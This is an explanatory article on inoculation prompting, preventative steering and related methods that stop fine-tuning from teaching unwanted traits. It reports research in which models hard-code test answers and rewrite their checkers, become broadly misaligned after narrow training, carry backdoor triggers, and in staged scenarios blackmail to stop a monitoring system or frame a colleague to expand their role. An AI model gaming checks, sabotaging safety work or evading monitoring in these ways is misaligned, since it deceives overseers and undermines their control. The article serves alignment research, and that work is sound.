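# Inoculation prompting, preventative steering and related ways to stop fine-tuning from teaching unwanted traits

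## Fine-tuning on data that teaches something unwanted

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to give a model a house style, a specialist skill or a fixed output format, and a few thousand examples are often enough. But a model tends to learn whatever the examples have in common, including things nobody meant to teach. Several methods try to prevent this without losing the intended training. Inoculation prompting, for instance, adds an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, and leaves it out once the model is in use. Other methods do something similar with the model's internal activations or with a removable set of weights.

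A small coding experiment illustrates the problem these methods address. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) replaced the solutions in a standard collection of beginners' Python problems. Each training prompt describes a task and shows one test that the answer has to pass, and each training answer is a function that just returns the value the test checks for. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the test is that the list 3, 9, 4 gives 9, the training answer is a function that returns 9 for any list.

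The model in the experiment, Qwen-2-7B, was a base model, which could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. It therefore had useful things to learn from these answers, such as valid syntax and replying to a request with code, but it also learned to cheat. To distinguish correct solutions from cheating, the researchers ran the model's answers to new problems against the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a solution as correct if it passed all three tests and as reward hacking if it passed only the visible one. Reward hacking is the general name for scoring well on a check without doing the task that the check is meant to measure.

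A trait here means any measurable tendency in a model's behaviour. In this example, writing working Python is the desired trait and hard-coding the answer is the undesired one. Better examples would remove the problem, and they are probably the right remedy when they are affordable. But checking thousands of answers properly can cost more than the fine-tuning itself, and sometimes nobody knows how to check them.

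### How training puts a trait into the weights

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and p for the model, so that p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that response after that prompt. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is a product over the tokens of the response:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs (x, y) and tries to make each y more probable. It does so by lowering a loss, the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities:

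L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often several times.

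The formula treats the Python and the cheating the same way. When the model assigns a high probability to a loop or a call to a library function and a low probability to the hard-coded 9, the 9 produces a large loss, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. A token that already has a high probability produces almost no loss and changes the weights very little. Inoculation prompting tries to use this effect by making the bad answer likely before training begins.

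Implementations differ in which tokens they include in the loss. The formula above includes only the response, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service does. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, included the prompt as well and found that this made inoculation prompts suppress neighbouring traits more strongly, so results from the two set-ups aren't exactly comparable.

Some methods add text, c, to the prompt during training. The training pair (x, y) becomes (c + x, y), and training raises p(y | c, x). Users later send x alone, so a recurring question with these methods is how much of what the model learned with c carries over to p(y | x).

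Reinforcement learning has no fixed y. The model writes its own responses, and a grader, which may be a short program or another model, gives each one a score. In the version that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes, the platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a grader written by the customer, and applies a policy-gradient update. In its simplest form that update moves the weights along

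(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

where R is the grader's score and b is a baseline, such as the average score for the same prompt. Responses that beat the average become more probable and the rest become less so. If the grader runs only the visible test, a function that returns 9 earns the same score as an honest solution.

The one real difference from the supervised case is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples (on-policy), whereas the hard-coded answers in the Python experiment came from outside the model (off-policy). OpenAI warns customers in its guide that a model with a success rate of zero can't improve through reinforcement learning, because there is nothing to reinforce. The same should hold for cheating, since the model has to produce a hack before the grader can reward it. Adding a request to cheat as a defence may therefore make the hack appear sooner.

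### Activations and adapters

All the models here are transformers, which represent each token as a long vector of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is usually written h. Some traits correspond reasonably well to a direction in this space, so moving h along that direction makes the model more flattering, for example, or more malicious. Preventative steering uses such a direction, called a persona vector v, and replaces h with h + εv during training, where ε sets the strength of the push.

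The other piece is the LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing a large weight matrix W, the training program leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

(Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant.) For a square matrix with 4,000 rows, W holds 16 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32, meaning that B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, holds 256,000, or 1.6% as many. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and little space to store. Microsoft's hosted fine-tuning service uses LoRA, according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Adapters are also easy to remove. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) use this to compare the model with its original version during training. They run it once with the adapter and once without,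 and the second run gives the original model's predictions. A developer can also attach two adapters at once, train one of them and later discard the other.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on examples of one bad habit can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or argued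 that AI should enslave humans. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50%.

These percentages depend on which questions the researchers selected and how another model judged the answers, and Betley and colleagues caution that such tests may not predict practical harm. The effect also varies a lot with the model and the data. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code, about 4% of its general answers were misaligned, compared with 25% after training on subtly bad legal advice. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, several groups have found the effect in different model families, and with datasets as different as risky financial advice and number sequences.

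In the study's controls, training on secure code in the same format did not produce broad misalignment, which rules out fine-tuning on code alone as the cause. The misalignment also failed to appear when the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers, since supplying insecure code on request is not malicious in the way that secretly giving it to someone who wanted working code is. Whether or not "intent" is the right word for what a network picks up, the result means that a developer can change what a model learns from an answer by changing the prompt that precedes it.

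Stopping training early does not look like a solution, because a developer who stopped before the misalignment appeared would also give up some of the coding skill. Researchers checked another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps during fine-tuning. The versions trained on insecure and secure code began to differ in their tendency to give misaligned answers after about 40 steps, while skill at the coding task was still improving.

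### One dataset, two traits

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, use the term selective learning for the general problem of teaching a model one behaviour from a dataset without also teaching it another. In a toy example, they rewrote the answers to school mathematics questions so that every answer was correct, in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 responded to unrelated prompts in Spanish and in capitals. Selective learning would mean that the model learned to write in capitals but not in Spanish from this data.

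In a companion experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. Someone who wanted only French could delete the Spanish half of that data. Deleting examples can't separate the two traits in the capitals-and-Spanish data, because every example shows both.

Real datasets presumably fall somewhere between. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) built six such datasets, in which 95% of the examples showed both traits and 5% showed only the desired one. One pairs useful decision support with dangerous medical advice. Training on only the clean 5%, which is what a perfect filter would leave, taught much less of the desired trait than a full-sized clean dataset did. Training on it for longer recovered some of the trait but badly damaged response quality.

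To judge whether a method achieves selective learning, developers need to know how well the model learns the desired trait as well as how well the method suppresses the undesired one. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that setting the learning rate to zero prevents emergent misalignment perfectly, because the model learns nothing. A subtler mistake is to treat a narrow habit, such as giving bad medical advice, as the desired trait and its broad spread as the undesired one. Any method that stops the model from generalising will do well on that test, though few customers want such a model. The paper's experiments therefore pair traits that both generalise, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment, and measure both on new prompts.

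### What a host may not know

Much fine-tuning is done through hosted services, where a customer uploads examples, or prompts and a grader, and the host trains its own model on them and serves the result. OpenAI has run such a service, though its *Deprecations* page lists January 6, 2027 as the date its self-serve platform stops taking new jobs, even from active customers. A customer can add an inoculation prompt by editing the file before uploading it, but never handles the weights, so only the host can add a vector to the residual stream or attach a second adapter.

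The host may lack information that a researcher takes for granted. It may not know the customer's purpose, be able to name the undesired trait, or have labels showing which examples contain that trait, and it can have one of these without the others.

Training data often doesn't reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning. A file of insecure code might come from a firm with a careless archive, or from a security team that wants a model to test its defences against. Betley and colleagues mention the second as a common reason for narrow fine-tuning. Preventing the model from learning to write insecure code would help the firm but defeat the security team's purpose. Tan and colleagues could treat either trait as the unwanted one in their dataset of Spanish answers in capitals, and nothing in the data shows which one a customer would want to suppress.

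Inoculation prompting also requires someone to know the undesired behaviour before writing the prompt, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. That is easy enough for hard-coded answers, but harder for another dataset that Tan and colleagues tried, in which the model merely professes odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also produced some emergent misalignment, and a reviewer reading the file seems unlikely to name malice as the trait to guard against. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which the files held only number sequences written by a misaligned model. Training on them could pass on the misalignment even after the researchers had removed numbers with ugly associations, such as 666. OpenAI automatically screens training files before a job runs, but a screen for harmful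 content has little to detect in a list of numbers.

Conditional training needs labels because it tags each example as good or bad, whereas an inoculation prompt needs only a description of the trait. A host could also have labels without being able to name the trait. For example, customer ratings might mark some answers as poor without anyone having worked out what is wrong with them. A grader's scores are also a kind of label, although in the Python case a grader that ran only the visible test would mark every hack as good.

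Even a few reliable labels help. Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave the inoculation prompt only to the mixed examples, and trained on the clean 5% more often, with ordinary prompts. On average across their six datasets, the models kept more of the desired trait and showed less of the undesired one than when every example carried the inoculation prompt. Mistaking a mixed example for a clean one brought the undesired trait back, while inoculating a clean example by mistake barely weakened the suppression. This suggests that a host unsure about an example would do better to treat it as mixed.

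Grant and colleagues use the term "defensive object" for a prompt or vector that is present during training and absent afterwards. A frozen adapter also fits this description. Conditional training fits less well because it keeps a tag in place at deployment. Context distillation also fits less well, because it uses its prompt to produce the training answers and then trains without it.

| Method | What it adds | What happens to it later |
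|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction in the training prompts that asks for the undesired trait | Absent at deployment |
| Preventative steering | A persona vector for the undesired trait, in the residual stream | Absent at deployment |
| Conditional training | A tag on each example for its quality or behaviour | The good tag stays in the prompt at deployment |
| Context distillation | A prompt that brings out the behaviour to be copied, while a model writes the training answers | Absent from the training examples and at deployment |
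| Frozen trait adapter | A LoRA adapter that already carries the undesired trait, with its weights fixed | Detached before deployment |

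## Inoculation prompting

Two groups arrived at inoculation prompting independently in 2025. When Wichers and colleagues found that they were testing the same idea as Tan and colleagues, Daniel Tan suggested the name. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the undesired trait, such as hard-coding the answer to a visible test.
2. Write a short instruction that makes the original model show this trait. In the Python experiment, one instruction said that the code should "only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs".
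3. Add the instruction to the training prompts, which turns each pair (x, y) into (x′, y). The response y stays as it was, hack included.
4. Fine-tune as usual, which raises p(y | x′).
5. Leave the instruction out once the model is in use, so that the model receives x.

As with the insecure code that users had explicitly requested, the intuition is that learning to comply with a request need not change how the model answers people who didn't make it. The actual effect on the gradient is more complicated, but this explanation is enough to follow the experiments.

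Researchers differ on where to put the instruction. Tan and colleagues used the system prompt, which a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Wichers and colleagues put it in the user's message, because in early trials using the system prompt reduced the desired skill more. Grant and colleagues wrote three versions, picked one at random for each training example and placed it at the start of the first user message. A developer can also add the opposite instruction at deployment, such as a request for a general solution, though the method doesn't require this.

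### One file, two different models

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on the mathematics answers in Spanish and capital letters, which normally teach GPT-4.1 both habits. They added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." to every training example and fine-tuned the model through OpenAI's service. They then removed the instruction and sent the model 100 unrelated prompts. It almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When they trained on the same answers with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses.", the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. Neither combination appeared in the training data, where every answer was in both Spanish and capitals.

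The separation was imperfect, because inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its habit of writing in capitals. The researchers couldn't explain why. They report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not have this problem, but its results depended a good deal on the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, 35% of its answers were in English and capitals when the system prompt called it a helpful assistant, compared with 75% when the prompt also asked it to be concise. Inoculation against capitals worked far better, with at least 96% of answers in ordinary lower-case Spanish under both prompts.

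In the dataset that was half Spanish and half French, Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only and gave the French half no system prompt. Without this treatment, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, and with it, the model never did. Inoculating the French half instead stopped the model from answering in French. The treatment requires knowing which examples are in which language. The result also has a simpler possible explanation. Neither the French examples nor the test prompts had a system prompt, so the model may have learned to answer in French whenever the system prompt was missing. A replication with German and Spanish gave the untreated half a neutral system prompt and tested with a different one, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

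### Inoculating against malice

Tan and colleagues also ran a more useful test, of whether the method prevents emergent misalignment. They used three datasets that cause it: the insecure code, low-stakes reward hacks, and the answers expressing odd tastes. They added the same system prompt to all three, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." After training, they removed the prompt and asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. A judge model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 50 as misaligned. The prompt prevented almost all of the misalignment that each dataset normally produced. It also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although training without the prompt had caused less misalignment in these models.

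The result for odd tastes is surprising, since those answers contain no obvious malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still associates such answers with ill intent, and that the prompt accounts for that intent. Their explanation is a guess, but it is useful to know that one general sentence worked on three rather different datasets.

The inoculation prompt did not remove the narrow habits. When tested without it, the inoculated models still wrote highly insecure code, committed low-stakes hacks like those in their training data, and preferred unpopular things. However, the model trained on hacks hard-coded fewer answers to realistic programming problems. This result would suit the security team but not the firm with the careless archive, which would need a different prompt.

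On two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA, the inoculated insecure-code models did about as well as models trained on the same data without the prompt. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, they complied slightly more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### What the prompt has to mention

Tan and colleagues tested whether any unusual text in the training prompts would have the same effect, simply by making training look different from deployment. They trained on the insecure code with three more prompts. One stated that the model's code often contains a subtle error, and it prevented emergent misalignment, as the general prompt about malice had. A placebo with nearly the same wording left out the error and stated only that users often ask for code. It did not prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a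 meaningless trigger string.

They also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an arbitrary association and then used it for inoculation. They first trained the model to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers only. When these answers came with a neutral system prompt, the model started answering in German as Bob too, but when they came with "You are Alice.", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt gave no such protection, so its effect must come from what the model had learned about Alice. In a version with Spanish and capitals, the Bob prompt worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was weaker than an explicit request for capitals.

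The prompt's description has to fit the training data fairly closely. In another experiment, the researchers built a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They mixed 6,000 insecure programs, each with a trigger string in the request, with 6,000 secure programs without it. The general prompt about malice did little to stop the trigger from producing misaligned answers. Telling the model that the assistant is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token worked much better. Someone could write that prompt without knowing the trigger or which examples were poisoned, but they would need to suspect a backdoor.

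One result from Tan and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. They told a GPT-4.1 model to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. Training an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the lists raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Inoculation prompts about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. For this dataset, the word "owl" seems to matter more than the prompt's meaning, though the researchers describe the finding as preliminary.

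### Four tests on smaller models

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on small open models and, unlike Tan and colleagues, focused on whether the models still learned a useful skill.

| Training data | Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems with hard-coded answers | Qwen-2-7B (base), Mixtral Instruct | Writing correct code | Hard-coding the tested value |
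| Restaurant reviews with scores | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Judging how positive a review is | Giving reviews a higher score for mentioning ambiance |
| Greatest-common-divisor problems | Gemma 2B Instruct | Solving the problem | Agreeing with a user who is wrong |
| Replies from a Reddit debating forum | Qwen-2-7B (base) | Persuasive writing | Insulting people |

The main baseline was Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, a 2024 method by Lyu and colleagues. It leaves the training data alone and adds a safety instruction only when the model is in use, for example by asking for a general solution. This is a fair comparison because the method takes as little effort as inoculation prompting and requires the same knowledge of what might go wrong, so if it worked as well, there would be no reason to change the training prompts.

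In the Python setting, all four inoculation prompts beat this baseline even when every training answer was a hack. With two of them, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning, presumably because it still learned the useful part of the answers. When only half the training answers were hacks, all four prompts improved on the original model. Irrelevant instructions, such as avoiding C# or using lower-case letters, did much worse. For Mixtral Instruct, which already followed instructions, the gains over the original model were slight.

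In the restaurant training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. Wichers and colleagues inoculated with statements such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern, and even the worst of six did substantially better than the test-time instruction. Similar sentences about food or shoe size did much worse than the correct description.

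In the greatest-common-divisor data, a user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right, and the assistant praises the user and then works through the problem. The user is right in every example, so the model can learn to agree even when a user is wrong. Most training prompts that told the model to treat the user's solution as correct reduced this sycophancy, both on the same kind of problem and on others. They usually lowered accuracy a little on greatest common divisors and raised it on a different arithmetic task. Wichers and colleagues also tried seven test-time instructions warning that the user might be mistaken, but the best made only a minor difference.

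The Reddit training data consisted of about 24,000 replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of five inoculation prompts produced less harassment than the test-time instruction, and strongly worded requests for a mean reply worked better than mild ones. A request for a reply that "will trigger a moderation API" failed, although it describes roughly the same behaviour. The inoculated models scored slightly higher for persuasiveness, but the judge was another language model, which may rate arguments higher just for being polite.

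### Choosing a prompt before training

Testing a prompt by fine-tuning with it is expensive. Wichers and colleagues propose a cheaper rule: give each candidate prompt to the original model, measure how often the model then shows the undesired trait, and choose the prompt with the highest rate. They support this with a simple model of what training does. On some scale for the trait, let

- T₀ be the original model's level without the prompt,
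- Tₚ its level with the prompt, and
- T* the level in the training data.

If fine-tuning with the prompt succeeds completely, it moves the model from Tₚ to T* when the prompt is present. If a fraction k of this change carries over to cases without the prompt, the fine-tuned model's level without it is

T₀ + k · (T* − Tₚ)

Suppose the training data score 90 for sycophancy, the original model scores 10, and k is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's score to 90. If a prompt lifts the original model to 80 before training, 10 points are left to learn, so the trained model scores 20 without the prompt. A weaker prompt that lifts the original model to 30 leaves 60 points to learn, so the trained model scores 70 without it.

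The same formula applies to the desired trait, so a good prompt should elicit as little of that trait as possible. Wichers and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 mini on answers that deliberately mixed styles. When the answers were playful and brief, and the training prompt asked for brevity, the model learned almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness suppressed both traits, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Across 32 measurements, k was close to 1 and fell somewhat for larger changes. But these were all styles the model could easily adopt on request, and k may be much lower for harder skills.

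For the main experiments, the researchers measured the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the undesired trait and how well it inoculated against that trait. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit, and 0.57 for both the greatest-common-divisor problems and Mixtral on Python. Each value was calculated from a modest number of prompts, including neutral and irrelevant instructions. Some of the correlation therefore arises because irrelevant instructions neither elicit the trait nor protect against it.

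The rule seems more useful for discarding bad prompts than for finding the best one. On the greatest-common-divisor problems, every prompt that failed to raise sycophancy in the original model also failed to inoculate, but three prompts that raised it a lot did not work well either. For Mixtral, an example of a hard-coded solution produced no hacking beforehand but was still a good inoculation prompt.

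The rule failed altogether for the Qwen-2-7B base model on Python. None of the prompts elicited any hacking before training, so the rule could not rank them, yet Wichers and colleagues found that some were effective. They attribute the failure to the base model's poor grasp of instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule worked reasonably well in the Reddit experiment, which used the same base model. A request for a rude reply may be easier to understand than a request for code that fails on purpose.

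Safety training can cause a similar problem in a finished assistant. Riché and colleagues found that their prompts often failed to elicit bad medical advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. They generated ten rewordings of the misalignment prompt and kept the one that elicited the most misalignment: "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." This kind of search takes no training, but ranking the prompts requires knowing which trait to look for and having a way to measure it.

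### Wording, training time and clean data

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how well it works. In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Tan and colleagues found something similar with insecure code. Prompts that mentioned malice almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while prompts that only mentioned being evil reduced it somewhat less.

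In another failure, Wichers and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with prompts that asked the model to praise the user. After fine-tuning, the model praised users less when they gave wrong answers, but it still agreed with those answers, because the prompts had asked for praise rather than agreement. A developer who checked only for flattering language would have wrongly concluded that the sycophancy was gone.

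Inoculation may also wear off. In preliminary experiments with the Python and Reddit data, it became less effective when training ran for more steps. Wichers and colleagues suspect that long training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, and suggest mixing in general instruction-following data to preserve it. The Python runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps, so this matters for longer runs.

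A company might want to add an inoculation prompt as a precaution without knowing whether its data need one. To test whether this does any harm, Wichers and colleagues trained models on clean versions of their datasets with the prompts in place, and found no significant loss of performance on any of the tasks. On IFEval, a general test of instruction following, the prompt made no difference after the Python training but lowered the score after the Reddit training.

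With mixed data, Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave the clean examples other prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. They used roughly equal shares of neutral prompts, unrelated statements, paraphrases of the opposite instruction, and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. A clean example that appeared several times could have a different prompt each time.

Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with explicit requests for the undesired behaviour. The inoculated Qwen2.5-7B base model also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. More generally, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) both report that suppressed behaviour can return under some prompts.

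### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an inoculation prompt can make hacks appear sooner, because the model writes its responses with the prompt in place. Suppose a model hacks in one out of 1,000 responses under ordinary prompts, but in half of its responses when the prompt invites it to. If the training program samples eight responses to each problem, fewer than 1% of these sets of eight will contain a hack without the invitation, and more than 99% will with it. A grader that can't detect hacks gives them full marks, so hacking may take over within the first few updates, leaving the model with less practice at solving the problems honestly.

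In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues get around this by generating responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training the model as if it had written them under a prompt that permits it. They report that this prevents several kinds of gaming, including special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that checks the answer, and sycophancy. The drawback is that training is no longer strictly on-policy, because the model is updated under a different prompt from the one that produced the response.

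The ordinary version, with the same prompt for both, does work in some environments. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a number puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the program that checks it. It can therefore earn the reward by rewriting the checker to accept anything, while the researchers can still test whether the arithmetic is right.

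The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% contained hacks. Reinforcement learning then increased the hacking until the model did it more than 96% of the time. As an inoculation prompt, the researchers added a note describing the loophole and saying that the test would pass if the model used it. With the note, the model hacked nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. When they removed the note for testing, hacking almost disappeared, and the same happened with Qwen3-8B.

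But the model also became worse at the puzzle early in training and recovered only partly, which is what one would expect if it spent most of its training rewriting the checker. Other remedies preserved more skill:

- Subtracting part of the reward whenever the model hacked let its puzzle-solving recover and keep improving.
- Removing the hacks from the initial fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method.
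- Telling the model not to tamper with the test suppressed hacking quickly but held correct solutions near 40%. A stricter version of the warning reduced them to zero.

Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the data where possible and otherwise penalising hacks. Both methods require a way to recognise a hack. This is trivial in this environment, where any change to the checker or the numbers reveals one, but much harder when a customer has written the grader and nobody knows its loopholes. An inoculation prompt needs only a description of the loophole, or perhaps a general statement that only passing the tests matters.

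### Letting the model hack without becoming misaligned

Inoculation prompting can also be used when the model is expected to hack, to keep the hacking from leading to broader misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested this in Anthropic's production training environments, and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their work. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the system prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned. This was the most reliable remedy the Anthropic researchers tried.

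Attempts to reproduce the result outside Anthropic have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny found a benefit when they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating was the way to pass. In the system prompt, they hinted at the available hacks. For the inoculated runs, they added that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

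Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by combining an automated auditor's scores with results from two staged scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned, while those that learned to hack with it scored about the same as models that never hacked. Each condition had five training runs, but the experiment used only one model and one small environment.

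### Trying to inoculate in advance

*Shallow Beliefs* mainly tests whether a developer can inoculate a model before training that the developer doesn't control. If so, a host could treat its model once and leave every customer's prompts unchanged. Jose and Stastny used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many invented articles and reports that all take some claim for granted. They generated about 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

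The documents seemed to work, in that the model spoke well of reward hacking in direct questions and debates and judged its own hacks more favourably. But when the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, the model learned to hack faster and became more misaligned than if it had never read the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the ordinary hacking models. Adding an inoculation prompt during the reinforcement learning still helped, although one of the prompts was unreliable on these models.

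A further experiment used about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an act by its results. A model trained on these documents did give more such answers after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents at this scale can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and general bad character. A larger or more specific set of documents might do better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) takes a related approach, using an invented word as a label in the later training prompts. For now, a host can't assume that a model that approves of hacking when asked about it will be safe to train on a flawed grader.

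### Use in released models

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in released models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the technique among the company's measures against reward hacking and says that it was used "in our highest-risk settings". A footnote, which also appears in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, says that the company had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate its reinforcement-learning environments for anything that might encourage a model to seek power. No rating exceeded 18 out of 100, and the highest went to mathematics problems with an inoculation prompt. The prompt's wording may have raised those ratings, since text that invites bad behaviour looks suspicious to a reviewer.

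By April 2026 inoculation prompting had a smaller role. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview calls it "a backup mitigation for misaligned generalization", used alongside checks of the training environments and monitoring of the data. The checks had found and fixed many problems but missed others, and the company had reduced but not eliminated the direct effects of reward hacking. The *training a misaligned reward seeker* post, about an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, recommends the same combination, with inoculation prompting to limit the harm from hacks that the other measures miss. Anthropic's statements don't include a measurement of how much the prompts contribute, and they concern environments the company designed itself, not graders that customers supply to a hosted service.

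## Steering along a persona vector during training

Preventative steering pushes the model directly towards the undesired trait by adding a persona vector to its activations during training. An inoculation prompt instead relies on the model understanding an instruction and acting on it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced both the vectors and this use of them. In a blog post for Anthropic, the researchers behind inoculation prompting describe preventative steering as a variant of their method.

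### Making the vector

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Riché and colleagues give a detailed version of the recipe, which goes as follows for a trait such as malice:

1. Ask another model, such as GPT-4.1, to write five pairs of system prompts and 50 questions likely to bring the trait out. One prompt in each pair requests malice and the other requests the opposite.
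2. Have the original model answer each question ten times under each prompt. This gives 2,500 answers under the malicious prompts and 2,500 under the opposing ones.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for malice and for coherence. Keep a pair of answers only if the malicious prompt produced a malice score of at least 50, the opposing prompt produced a score below 50, and both answers scored at least 50 for coherence.
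4. Record the residual stream at one layer for the remaining answers. Average it over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers.
5. Subtract the average for the opposing prompt from the average for the malicious one.

For each pair of prompts, the result is

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

where h̄₊ is the average activation in the malicious answers and h̄₋ the average in the others. The final vector is the mean of the five. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common. If one of the numbers in the residual stream averages 4 in both sets, it contributes nothing to v, and if it averages 7 in the malicious answers and 2 in the others, it contributes 5.

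Grant et al. and Kaczér et al. compare the malicious answers with answers from an ordinary helpful assistant, not a deliberately kind one. Their vectors presumably represent the difference between normal and malicious behaviour, whereas a vector made with opposing prompts may also reflect how exaggerated kindness differs from normal behaviour.

The judge has to filter the answers because a safety-trained model often refuses to play a villain, and if those refusals stayed in the malicious set, v would partly point towards refusing. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, consider the filter essential, especially for half-trained models, whose answers are often incoherent. They extracted vectors from the open model OLMo-3-7B at many points in its pretraining, using only 20 questions and five wordings of each request. Because a base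 model doesn't reliably obey system prompts, they described a malicious character called Alex and had the model continue the story.

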